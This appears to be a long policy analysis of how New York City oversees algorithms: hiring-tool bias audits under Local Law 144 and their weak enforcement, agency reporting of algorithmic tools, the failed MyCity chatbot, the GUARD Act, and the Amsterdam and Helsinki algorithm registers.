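### Auditors, vendors and the data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, and one interviewee did not want to be quoted. The interviews therefore show what kinds of problem came up, but not how often.

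Most interviewees liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which comes out wrong but makes the later ones possible. They disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared companies for an audit, some did the calculations, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several combined these services.

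The law does not stop an auditor from selling other services to the same client, which could affect the auditor's independence. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others defended working closely with clients, and one said a client had needed better data practices before a good audit was possible. That is a fair point, but a firm that earns more from advice than from audits has a reason to keep its clients happy. Two interviewees said broader consulting was more lucrative than auditing.

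Some early audits did not meet the law's basic requirement of independence. According to Groves and colleagues, some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and considered that independent.

Auditors have little discretion in how they calculate the impact ratio but a lot in which data they use. One auditor said the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to sample a client's records, and that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees denied doing so, but a reader of a published report would have no way to check.

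Auditors also depended on vendors for much of the data. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and two interviewees said nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access to data they needed. Auditors often had only limited access through a database or software interface. One described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the auditing team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it wanted.

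Some employers had never collected demographic data. One auditor described clients who kept no records of ethnicity or gender because the subject was sensitive, and who concluded that their tools could not be biased. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that auditors often filled such gaps by inferring race and gender from names, which the city's rules forbid. One client with no gender data assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the national population is.

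The audits did have some value inside companies, whether or not employers made the results public. One auditor said the audits gave each client a single document describing its AI system, which got staff talking about how the company used it. Clients who saw a poor result typically first insisted they had sent the wrong data, and only later accepted it.

### Why an employer might not publish

If an employer's audit shows an impact ratio of 0.7, posting the audit meets the city's requirement but gives applicants and regulators evidence for a discrimination case. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had created a safe harbor, a promise not to use an audit against an employer that published it to obey a local law. If the employer keeps using the tool without posting the audit, it risks a fine.

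The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The $500 limit on a first violation would reduce this by $1,000, and failures to notify candidates could add to it. The study argues that a discrimination case can cost much more, but the one it cites, an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, settled for $365,000, so publishing looks cheaper on these two figures alone.

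The probabilities change the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the city imposes the maximum fine, and let *q* be the increase in the chance of a $365,000 case if the employer publishes. Staying silent is cheaper when

*p* × $547,500 < *q* × $365,000,

which means when *p* is less than two-thirds of *q*. If publishing raises the chance of a case by 3 percentage points, its expected cost is $10,950. Silence then costs less as long as the chance of the maximum fine is below 2 percent.

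A city would rarely charge the maximum penalty for every day. At $500 a day, the lowest penalty for later violations, a year of unlawful use would cost about $182,000, and the chance of a fine would have to reach 6 percent before publishing became cheaper than risking the fine. The chance must have looked much lower than that to employers in the law's first two years, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

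An employer may be better off never commissioning an audit. This saves the auditor's fee and avoids creating a document that a plaintiff might obtain in a lawsuit, even if it was never published. *Null Compliance* calls this deliberate ignorance and compares it to the way some companies avoid learning about their own pollution. The employer can also give the tool's score less weight, so that the law no longer applies, or stop using the tool.

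Employers probably have more reason to publish their audits now than they did in 2023. The federal government has become less interested in cases based on unequal outcomes, although applicants can still sue. DLA Piper expects the State Comptroller's criticism to press the city to enforce the law more strictly, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. A fairly small rise in the risk of a fine could lead many employers to publish.

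### How much are employers hiding?

The best evidence that employers withhold bad results comes from auditors. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took its audit down before the Cornell search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked why it had removed the audit, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

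*Null Compliance* also makes a statistical argument that employers post only good results, but it is weaker than it looks. Auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. However, a tool violates the rule if even one group's ratio is below 0.8, and about half of the published audits in the larger collection contain such a ratio. That share is not far from what the auditors described, and it shows that employers do publish some unfavorable results.

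Published ratios can also look good even if no one is hiding anything. The rules allow pooled data, which can mask disparities, and let auditors leave out the smallest groups. A vendor that expects an audit may also fix its tool first, as the law's supporters hoped.

Many employers without published audits surely have no duty to publish one. Nearly a third of the Cornell sample had no open jobs in the city at the time. Others hire without scoring software, or give the score no more weight than an interview. Gerchick and colleagues point out that 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies have audits, while more than 98 percent use applicant tracking software, according to an industry estimate. But the law doesn't cover using such software only to store and sort applications.

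The 23 employers that told the researchers the law did not apply to them may well have been right, but they had an interest in that answer, and they were among the 7 percent who answered the survey. The law probably doesn't cover most employers because of how it defines the tools, and a smaller number are probably breaking it. Public documents cannot show how large that number is. To find out, someone with the legal power to demand an answer would have to ask employers what software they use and how they weigh its scores.

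## How New York City enforced its hiring law

DCWP was the public body best placed to put those questions to employers, but in the law's first two years it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit covering DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received two complaints about AEDTs in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

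### What the Comptroller's auditors found

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

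RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that three of the 12 calls got through. With so few calls, the true failure rate is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be low. If 311 misrouted only a quarter of such calls, the chance of nine or more failures in 12 would be less than 1 in 2,000.

Still, misrouted calls cannot be the main reason the city received so few complaints. If both recorded complaints came by phone and only one call in four got through, about eight of the city's more than eight million residents would have tried to complain in two years.

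The Comptroller's office also checked DCWP's reviews. DCWP had used publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to find 32 companies with published bias audits, and had identified one problem among them. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but according to DLA Piper, it didn't use the workbook or consult the office.

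The 17 potential violations may include several by the same company, so they do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law, and no tribunal has ruled on them. But a review that found only one is hard to defend, since most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked even the required start date.

All 32 companies had published something, so DCWP's review could not reveal anything about employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations presumably are. The review may also have discouraged employers from posting audits, because if an agency examines only those that do, posting one attracts its attention.

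### Why candidates rarely complain

The City of New York asks people who complain about a hiring tool for the tool's name and type, details of the job, any notice they received, and the reason they suspect a violation. Few candidates could supply all of that, since even a proper notice doesn't have to name the tool. Candidates learn that a tool is involved mainly from the notice, so an employer that illegally sends none is also less likely to face a complaint.

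Applicants are rejected, hear nothing or go to the next round, "and you don't know why", said Schellmann, the journalist who called the law toothless, in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Candidates who do know about a tool still cannot tell whether the law covers it, which is the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title. They also gain little personally from complaining, because the law provides for a civil penalty and gives them no new right to sue.

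DCWP had reason to suspect a problem well before the audit. In September 2024, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had received no complaints under the law. The auditors criticized DCWP for never investigating why there were so few.

Relying on complaints can work when people are able to recognize a violation. Workers usually know how many hours they worked and how much they were paid, so they can report a shortfall. When DCWP receives a complaint under its workplace laws, it checks for violations across the employer's entire workforce, according to citymeetings.nyc's *How often does the agency initiate investigations without a complaint being filed?* (2024). One well-informed person can therefore protect hundreds of others, but applicants screened by hiring software are rarely that well informed.

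### DCWP's reply

DCWP answered the Comptroller that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread violations, and that limited resources were the reason it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. As Timko and Schmidt summarize the reply, DCWP promised to

- clarify its filing instructions, train staff across divisions and track each complaint from intake to enforcement;
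- consult the Office of Technology and Innovation and review published audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year; and
- use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documentation.

DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might review some.

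The claim about evidence is weak. The agency received two complaints and reviewed 32 companies without using its own workbook, so it would not have found widespread violations even if they existed.

The argument that DCWP lacked resources is better. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The administration that left office just after the law passed had given the agency no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. She described an "education-first approach", which had included roundtables with employers, auditors and civil rights groups.

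That explains why DCWP might have struggled with a hard case, but not why it left easy ones alone. DCWP had drawn on the Office of Technology and Innovation when it wrote the rules, so it knew where to find technical help. Noticing that an audit is more than a year old also takes no expertise in AI. DCWP could have written to the employers whose 2023 audits had no visible update and asked whether they were still using the tool.

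### Could DCWP have investigated on its own initiative?

Two of the main sources on the law disagree about whether DCWP can enforce it proactively. *Null Compliance* states that the law does not give DCWP "proactive investigatory or discovery powers". The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it.

Local Law 144 has no clause on investigations. It sets penalties, sends penalty cases to a city tribunal, and lets the city's lawyers ask a court to order compliance. None of these steps depends on a complaint, but the law does not require employers to answer DCWP's questions. By contrast, another chapter of the city code lets DCWP "open an investigation on its own initiative" and requires anyone under investigation to provide the information it requests.

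The City Charter gives DCWP its general powers. Section 2203, quoted in Mondaq's *The Subpoena Power of the NYC Department of Consumer Affairs* (the agency's former name), lets the commissioner "initiate his own investigations relating to these matters" and, under subsection (f), serve subpoenas. DCWP cited the same subsection as its authority when it adopted the rules for the hiring law, so it evidently treats the law as part of its normal functions, though an employer might argue that hiring software is not one of "these matters".

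*Null Compliance* is therefore right about the text of the hiring law, and the Comptroller's auditors are right about what the agency can do. DCWP's conduct supports the auditors. It reviewed 32 companies it had found through publications, and it defended its reliance on complaints by citing its resources, not a lack of legal power.

The more serious gap is that DCWP might find little evidence if it used those powers. Neither the law nor the rules require employers to record how much weight they give a score or to file anything with the city, so a subpoena might produce no relevant documents. DCWP could question recruiters instead, but that would be slow, and their recollections would be easy to dispute. City & State New York (2026) reported that the Comptroller's office raised a similar concern about self-reporting in a separate audit of city agencies' own AI.

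### A new commissioner

Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP around the start of 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The agency soon had less reason to cite a lack of money. In March, Levine reported a preliminary budget of $74.7 million and 484 authorized posts (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, March 2026). By May, the figures were $78.5 million and 561 posts, the most in the agency's history (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, May 2026). The plan adds 181 posts by fiscal year 2029.

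Much of this had not yet happened. The number of people actually employed fell from 425 to 409 between the two hearings. Levine also said the first new posts would go toward implementing major new laws, and the hiring law is not new.

His two testimonies describe cases over delivery workers' tips and pay, storage rentals, solar panels, used cars and fees that employment agencies charge job seekers, but neither mentions Local Law 144. No fine under the law seems to have become public by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said in August that the agency "will begin enforcement" on July 5, 2023.

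There are some signs that this could change. On September 30, Levine gave a speech on the city's approach to AI. New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026) described the event as being about using existing tools and adding new guardrails. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes his strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. The hiring law is an obvious candidate. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools, pricing models and chatbots. But law firms have been predicting stricter enforcement since the Comptroller's audit, and they sell advice on how to prepare for it.

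In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP. Hoodline reports that the office would run an online complaint portal, do public outreach and recommend enforcement actions. These measures would help with the misrouted calls, but would do much less for candidates who never learn that software screened them.

### The DoorDash settlement

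In September 2026 the same agency won the largest worker settlement in the city's history. DoorDash, a food delivery company whose software manages its workforce, agreed to pay $131.5 million for violating the city's delivery worker laws, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). More than $115 million goes to over 260,000 workers, an average of roughly $440 each. The other $16 million or so covers penalties and costs. To collect that much under the hiring law, the city would have to fine about 29 employers the theoretical maximum for a full year.

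The investigation began after dozens of workers complained that DoorDash had paid them late or not at all. The Workers Justice Project, an advocacy group, helped many of them file their complaints. DCWP then used "detailed pay data" to look for breaches of the minimum pay rate that workers had not reported. Its new Research and Analytics Division helped recover the money, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

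It isn't clear from the city's announcement whether DoorDash was regularly required to report this data or handed it over during the investigation. Either way, the records had to exist, because a company can't pay people for deliveries without recording both. DCWP could then compare the payments with a legal minimum.

| | Hiring audit law | Delivery pay laws |
|---|---|---|
| What the affected person sees | A rejection, or no reply | Missing or late pay |
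| What decides whether there is a violation | Often the weight an employer gives a score | Amounts and dates of payment |
| Records | The employer may have none of the weight | Trip and pay data |
| Usual remedy | A fine | Back pay and compensation, plus penalties |

Better data partly explains the different results. With it, DCWP built a case involving 260,000 people from a few dozen complaints. But data cannot be the whole explanation, because DCWP had the published audits of 32 companies and still missed most of what the Comptroller's auditors noticed.

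DCWP may also have lacked the will to enforce the hiring law, although it was willing to take on large companies under other laws. In 2025, a settlement with Starbucks under the Fair Workweek Law, which regulates work schedules, accounted for $38.9 million of the $44.4 million the agency recovered for workers. That same year, Mayuga described an education-first approach to the hiring law, which she called an issue "outside the scope of the agency". Mamdani and Levine have made enforcement a priority in 2026, but this has not yet led to any known case under the hiring law.

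Money that companies owed to identifiable workers fits the pattern best. Unpaid workers know they haven't been paid and have a reason to complain, and an organization can bring them together. DCWP can calculate what each worker is owed and announce the total. In theory, it could seek money for job candidates too, because the City Charter (as hosted by American Legal Publishing) lets it order restitution and damages for a "consumer or worker" under any law it enforces. But it is hard to determine what a candidate lost because an employer skipped an audit, since the employer might have rejected the candidate anyway.

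Two wage settlements and one neglected law suggest that more staff and a determined commissioner will not be enough to make the hiring law work, but these are too few cases to tell the causes apart confidently.

The DoorDash settlement also sets up a way to catch future violations. DCWP is developing software with the Workers Justice Project and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory that will let workers send their trip and earnings data directly to the agency. DCWP will be able to spot underpayment before the workers do. Job candidates can't send similar data because they don't see their own scores or anyone else's, so DCWP would have to get the information from employers or vendors. The Council could make that easier by requiring large employers to keep a record of the scoring software they use and how they use its scores.

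### Banning a practice instead of auditing it

The City Council took a different approach to pricing algorithms. In November 2026 it voted overwhelmingly to ban companies from using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods or services. New York is the second city to pass such a ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. WilmerHale notes that DCWP supported the measure.

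The Council could have copied the hiring law's approach and required companies to publish a yearly audit of how their prices differ by race and sex. DCWP would have faced many of the same problems, with auditors choosing the data and companies deciding whether the law covered their software. Under a ban, the pricing practice itself is the violation, so a company can't comply by publishing a bad result and continuing the practice.

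A ban also rules out uses that might have benefited some customers, such as a lower price for people who could not otherwise afford a product. An audit requirement would have allowed those uses. The ban will also lead to arguments with companies about which discounts count as personalized prices.

Customers will also have some trouble detecting violations, because a shopper normally sees one price, much as a job candidate sees one rejection. But two shoppers can compare what an app charges them for the same item at the same moment, and DCWP can run the same test. If the prices differ, the customer who paid more has lost a definite sum, which makes the ban easier to enforce than the hiring law. DCWP would still need the company's pricing records to prove that personal data caused the difference, rather than the time of day or a particular store's stock.

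## New York City's reporting on its own algorithms

New York City's own agencies use algorithms to choose which child abuse investigations get a second review, to match students with schools and to compare faces with arrest photos. The city has tried to track these systems since 2018, but in August 2026 State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli said it still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use.

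### The 2018 task force

The city's first attempt was a task force on automated decision systems, launched in 2018 under Mayor Bill de Blasio. The task force took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to release a report, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*.

The city's task force on algorithms, created by Local Law 49 of 2018, never obtained a list of the systems it was supposed to advise on. The law gave it no power to demand information from agencies, and did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information or information whose release would interfere with police operations. In its November 2019 report, the task force proposed general principles and a new city official, but did not inventory or assess particular systems. Agencies did not have to follow its recommendations.

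De Blasio created the new post, the algorithms management and policy officer, through an executive order that year. The order also called for policies on the ethical use of algorithms. In the 25 months the order was in force, the city set up a framework for agencies to report their tools but wrote no policies on fair use and created no way to handle complaints, according to City & State's *State comptroller*. Mayor Eric Adams abolished the post in 2022 and gave its work to the new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). The City Council kept the reporting going by requiring it in Local Law 35 of 2022.

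### What agencies report under Local Law 35

Every year, agencies must report the algorithmic tools they used in the previous calendar year, and OTI publishes the entries. This is New York's version of the algorithm registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki. The latest edition, NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), came out in March and covers 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 listed a total of 86 tools and 39, including DCWP, reported none.

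New York City's list of algorithmic tools had 31 entries for 2022, 46 for 2023 and 55 for 2024. Some of the 2024 increase came from better reporting rather than new technology. The City Comptroller's office took part for the first time and listed Google Translate, which it has used since 2014. The Office of Technology and Innovation also lists Google Translate, and two offices list Zoom's automatic captions.

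An agency must list a tool only if it meets three criteria. The tool must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method, it must make or assist decisions about policies and how to carry them out, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests. Some of the examples OTI gives agencies appear below.

| System | Must the agency list it? | Reason |
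|---|---|---|
| Risk score, built with machine learning, that decides who can get a service | Yes | It meets all three criteria |
| Chatbot that answers residents' questions | Yes | Giving the public information counts as a material impact |
| Web form that applies eligibility rules from state law | No | Applying fixed rules does not count as data analysis |
| Statistical study of which clients have bad outcomes, sent to agency leaders | No | The agency is not using the study to make decisions |
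| Model that predicts which agency vehicles will break down | No | It has no material impact on the public |

The exclusion of fixed rules is a serious gap. A web form that misapplied an eligibility rule could turn away thousands of people who qualify for a benefit, and the agency would never have to list it. Agencies also apply the exclusion inconsistently. For example, the school system lists its admissions algorithm, which follows a fixed matching procedure, and a formula that averages teachers' observation scores using weights set in union bargaining.

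Local Law 35's definition of algorithmic tools also leaves out some applications of AI, as an OTI official told the Council (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024). So even if every agency reported perfectly, the city would not have a full inventory of its AI.

Each entry has up to 18 fields, including the tool's purpose, the date of first use, the kind of computation, the people it affects, the data it uses and the vendor's role. For 2025, OTI added fields for how autonomous each tool is and how often the agency uses it, after four feedback sessions in Queens libraries with 10 to 30 people each. No field covers accuracy, cost, differences between racial groups, or whether anyone has tested the tool.

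### Two entries

The Administration for Children's Services, the city's child welfare agency, runs about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance team can review about 3,000 of them. Since 2018 a machine learning model has helped choose which ones to review by estimating how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The model gives each investigation the score of its highest-risk child, and the team reviews the investigations with the highest scores.

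This is one of the fuller entries. A parent can learn from it that the score affects only which cases are reviewed, and that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score. A lawyer or council member could hold the agency to both statements. The entry also gives the size of the test set, 205,241 records, but not the result of the test, so readers cannot tell whether the model did better than chance.

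The entry also describes the data vaguely, as past and current involvement with child welfare, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. City & State reported in 2025 that the tool's variables included neighborhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status. The entry lists neither, but the agency retrained the model in 2025 and may have changed its variables.

The police department's entry on facial recognition gives less information. The department has used the technology since 2011 to compare images from investigations with arrest and parole photos, and trained investigators review the possible matches. The vendor, DataWorks, keeps its training data secret. The entry lists the frequency of use as "Not specified", as do the entries for the department's other two tools. A separate city law covers police surveillance technology, but this list doesn't include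 how often the software makes mistakes, even though a false match can lead to an arrest.

### The State Comptroller's two audits

DiNapoli's office first audited the city's oversight of AI in 2023, looking at the police, the school system, the child welfare agency and the Department of Buildings. It concluded that New York "does not have an effective AI governance framework".

The auditors found that tools could be left off the public list at several points. Agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, but the city published only 16. The Department of Probation had reported some of its tools, but the city advised that they didn't need to be disclosed. The school system never reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalized lesson plans. Pilot programs could also go undisclosed.

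The city's reporting also missed AI used by contractors. The Department of Buildings said it used no AI itself but allowed approved facade inspectors to use it. It did not think it was responsible for overseeing that use, so it kept no record of which tools they had. Because the department listed no tools for 2025, a building owner could not tell from the list whether an inspector had used AI to look for cracks.

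City & State reported that none of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purposes and outcomes of its tools. The police told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had evaluated their facial recognition software. The auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided what level of accuracy would be acceptable. The child welfare agency did better, keeping detailed records and taking steps to address possible bias.

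The follow-up audit of August 27, 2026 found that OTI had "partially implemented" all three of the 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. By April the city had convened a steering committee, worked on definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and started a risk assessment process. It still had no requirements for approving AI tools, no procedures for ensuring data quality or for monitoring accuracy and bias, and no definition of acceptable use.

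OTI had given a much more favorable account of its progress, saying in late 2025 that it had "addressed" 35 of the 37 goals in the Adams administration's AI Action Plan. In its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025), OTI promised new or updated policy documents "imminently". The city could evidently address nearly all the plan's goals without deciding who must approve an AI system or what would make one unacceptable.

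The inventory still depended on what agencies chose to report, and the risk assessments were voluntary or consultative, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. OTI replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That doesn't answer the criticism, because nobody knows how many tools agencies use, and the 86 documented could be nearly all of them or fewer than half. OTI could get a better idea by comparing the list with the city's purchasing records and software licenses, though this comparison would still miss free products and AI features that vendors add to software an agency already has.

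### The MyCity chatbot

The list included the MyCity chatbot, which the Adams administration launched in September 2023 to help business owners check city rules. In March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY jointly published answers it had given their reporters, which included illegal advice for businesses.

The chatbot generated answers stating that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash. Its answers also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

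Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left the chatbot online. Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city improved some answers and told users not to treat them as legal or professional advice, although the chatbot's purpose was to tell businesses what the law required.

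The City Comptroller, who is separate from the State Comptroller, audited the wider MyCity project in 2025. By then OTI had expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. When the auditors asked how to dispose of business trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. Of 48 user questions that OTI agreed the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

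OTI and the auditors disagreed about how bad this was, mostly because they divided by different numbers. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71 percent negative feedback, while OTI put it at about 2.25 percent, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200.

Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate. OTI's figure counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure is based on the roughly 3 percent of questions that users rated, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

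OTI also said that over 95 percent of the chatbot's responses were accurate. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), OTI had left some questions out of the total, and counting them all would have put accuracy for August between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. Even at 95 percent, the chatbot would have answered about 110 of 2,200 questions inaccurately in two months. That error rate might be tolerable for questions about summer camps, but a business that follows bad advice on tips can end up owing its workers money.

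The city's inventory included none of this. The 2025 entry names the vendors (Microsoft and the consulting firm EY) and the OpenAI model behind the chatbot. It describes the tool as "fully autonomous" and notes its expansion to general city services. It mentions that the city shut the chatbot down in February 2026 but doesn't explain why. OTI had been producing regular internal reports on the chatbot's accuracy and the problems that needed fixing. It could have summarized them in the entry, but Local Law 35 reporting has no field for such a summary.

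A newspaper story and a change of mayor led to the chatbot's shutdown. A member of Zohran Mamdani's transition team saw the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. In January 2026, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. It was offline by February 4, nearly two years after the first story.

The reporters could find the errors because anyone could type in a question. Outsiders can't test the child welfare model or the police's facial recognition software this way, so published test results would be one of the few ways to judge whether those tools work.

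### The GUARD Act

On November 25, 2025, while the chatbot was still running, the City Council voted 48 to 0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The bill was one of three in the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure). All three became law, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025).

- Local Law 188 creates the office. It must analyze agencies' tools, carry out pre-deployment assessments of their risks, take complaints and comments from the public, and conduct "corrective action", according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024).
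- Local Law 193 requires the office to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public.
- Local Law 195 requires it to publish a list of every AI system for which it has conducted a pre-deployment assessment.

The bills' main sponsor, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, wanted enforceable rules to replace guidance that agencies could ignore. The New York City Council says the standards will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, and that the new office will also take over reporting under Local Law 35.

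The law leaves the hardest decisions to the office. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Council before the vote that the bills did not specify standards for using AI or criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, the city's chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked instead whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies and whether there would be room to test low-risk tools.

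Both concerns are reasonable, and the office could address them by sorting tools by how much review they need before assessing them. Captions on a Zoom call need very little, while a model that ranks families by their risk of child abuse needs a lot, including a check of its results by someone outside the agency.

It is also unclear how much power "corrective action" gives the office. If it can order an agency to stop using a tool, it will be the first body in any of these attempts, other than the mayor and the agencies themselves, that clearly can. If it can only recommend changes, an agency could keep using the tool and wait for the pressure to pass, as the city did when the press covered the chatbot.

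The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. The budget has $1.4 million for six employees, but in July there was no sign that the office had opened, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*. City Hall said in August that the work was moving ahead. By early September, it had announced nothing more, City & State reported.

Six people could probably assess the new tools. The list grew by 31 tools in 2025, which would mean about five assessments per person per year, many of them simple. Assessing the tools already in use would be much harder, and it is too late to give them a pre-deployment assessment.

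The new office will also need some independence from OTI, which built the chatbot, tested it, measured its accuracy and published its inventory entry. When the city's auditors recommended structured testing, OTI replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023, the year the chatbot launched. If that test found the errors about tips and cash, they remained afterward. A pre-deployment assessment by the same people might also have cleared the chatbot.

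### Is an inventory a useful first step?

The case for starting with an inventory is that a city cannot check systems it doesn't know about. The 2018 task force had to give advice about systems nobody had listed for it. Outsiders have since found New York's list somewhat useful. City & State used it to report that at least one agency and four mayoral offices had used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails. The State Comptroller's auditors could show that tools were missing in 2020 partly because they had a published list to compare with the agencies' reports.

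The main argument against reporting on algorithms is that it can take the place of controlling them. The 2019 executive order called for both an inventory and rules on fair use, but the city delivered only the inventory. When the State Comptroller criticized the city in 2026 for lacking standards, the city pointed to the length of its list. Agencies now fill in the same form for automatic captions as for predictions of child abuse, which takes staff time and makes the important entries harder to find among the trivial ones.

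New York's record mostly supports the critics. Listing the city's algorithms was supposed to be a first step, but after eight years it has not led to a second one that works. The city needs an inventory to find systems already in use, but agencies can test new ones without it. OTI, for example, didn't need an inventory to check its own chatbot's answer on whether an employer can keep workers' tips.

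The city could keep the list and make it much more useful by adding a few fields for high-risk tools: what tests the agency ran, the results, who can switch the tool off, and where to complain. It could also let agencies report captioning and translation tools on a single line.

If the office opens, the GUARD Act could also make the existing list more useful. The city would then have one list of the tools its agencies use and another of the systems the office has assessed. Anyone could compare the two to see which tools agencies were using on the public without an assessment. Neither list would include a tool that an agency never disclosed.

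## Public algorithm registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city algorithm registers in September 2020. Departments in both cities took part voluntarily, while New York's agencies are required by law to report their tools, according to The Batch's *Transparency for smart cities*.

The two registers began with eight systems in total, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system that manages library stock. Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that sorts residents' reports about problems in public spaces, and a model that estimated whether someone was illegally renting out a home to tourists. Saidot, a Finnish company, built both websites.

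Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch government's national one on January 1, 2025, partly to save money, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). By mid-September 2025, the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page had 61 entries, 45 for systems in use, five for systems in development and 11 for retired ones. At least two more have appeared since, including one for a tool that identifies qualifying applications for tax relief. Helsinki's register has grown much less. In September 2026, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries, for the library system and eight chatbots, one of them no longer in use.

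### One entry, field by field

Amsterdam's register has included parking control from the start. The entry is titled *Tax enforcement*, and the city last changed it in July 2026. Cars with cameras drive through the city reading number plates, and software checks each plate against a national database of parking rights. If the driver has not paid, an inspector looks at the photographs before the city issues a fine.

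| Field | What Amsterdam entered | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and impact | The cars monitor more than 190,000 parking spaces | How many fines result |
| Considerations | Nothing | Why the city chose this method over others |
| Human intervention | Inspectors check the plate and look for exceptions, such as unloading | How often they overrule the software |
| Risk management | "Low risk"; a misread plate could lead to an undeserved fine, and drivers have six weeks to object online | How often this happens, and how many objections succeed |
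| Impact assessments | Three, including one on data protection | What they found |
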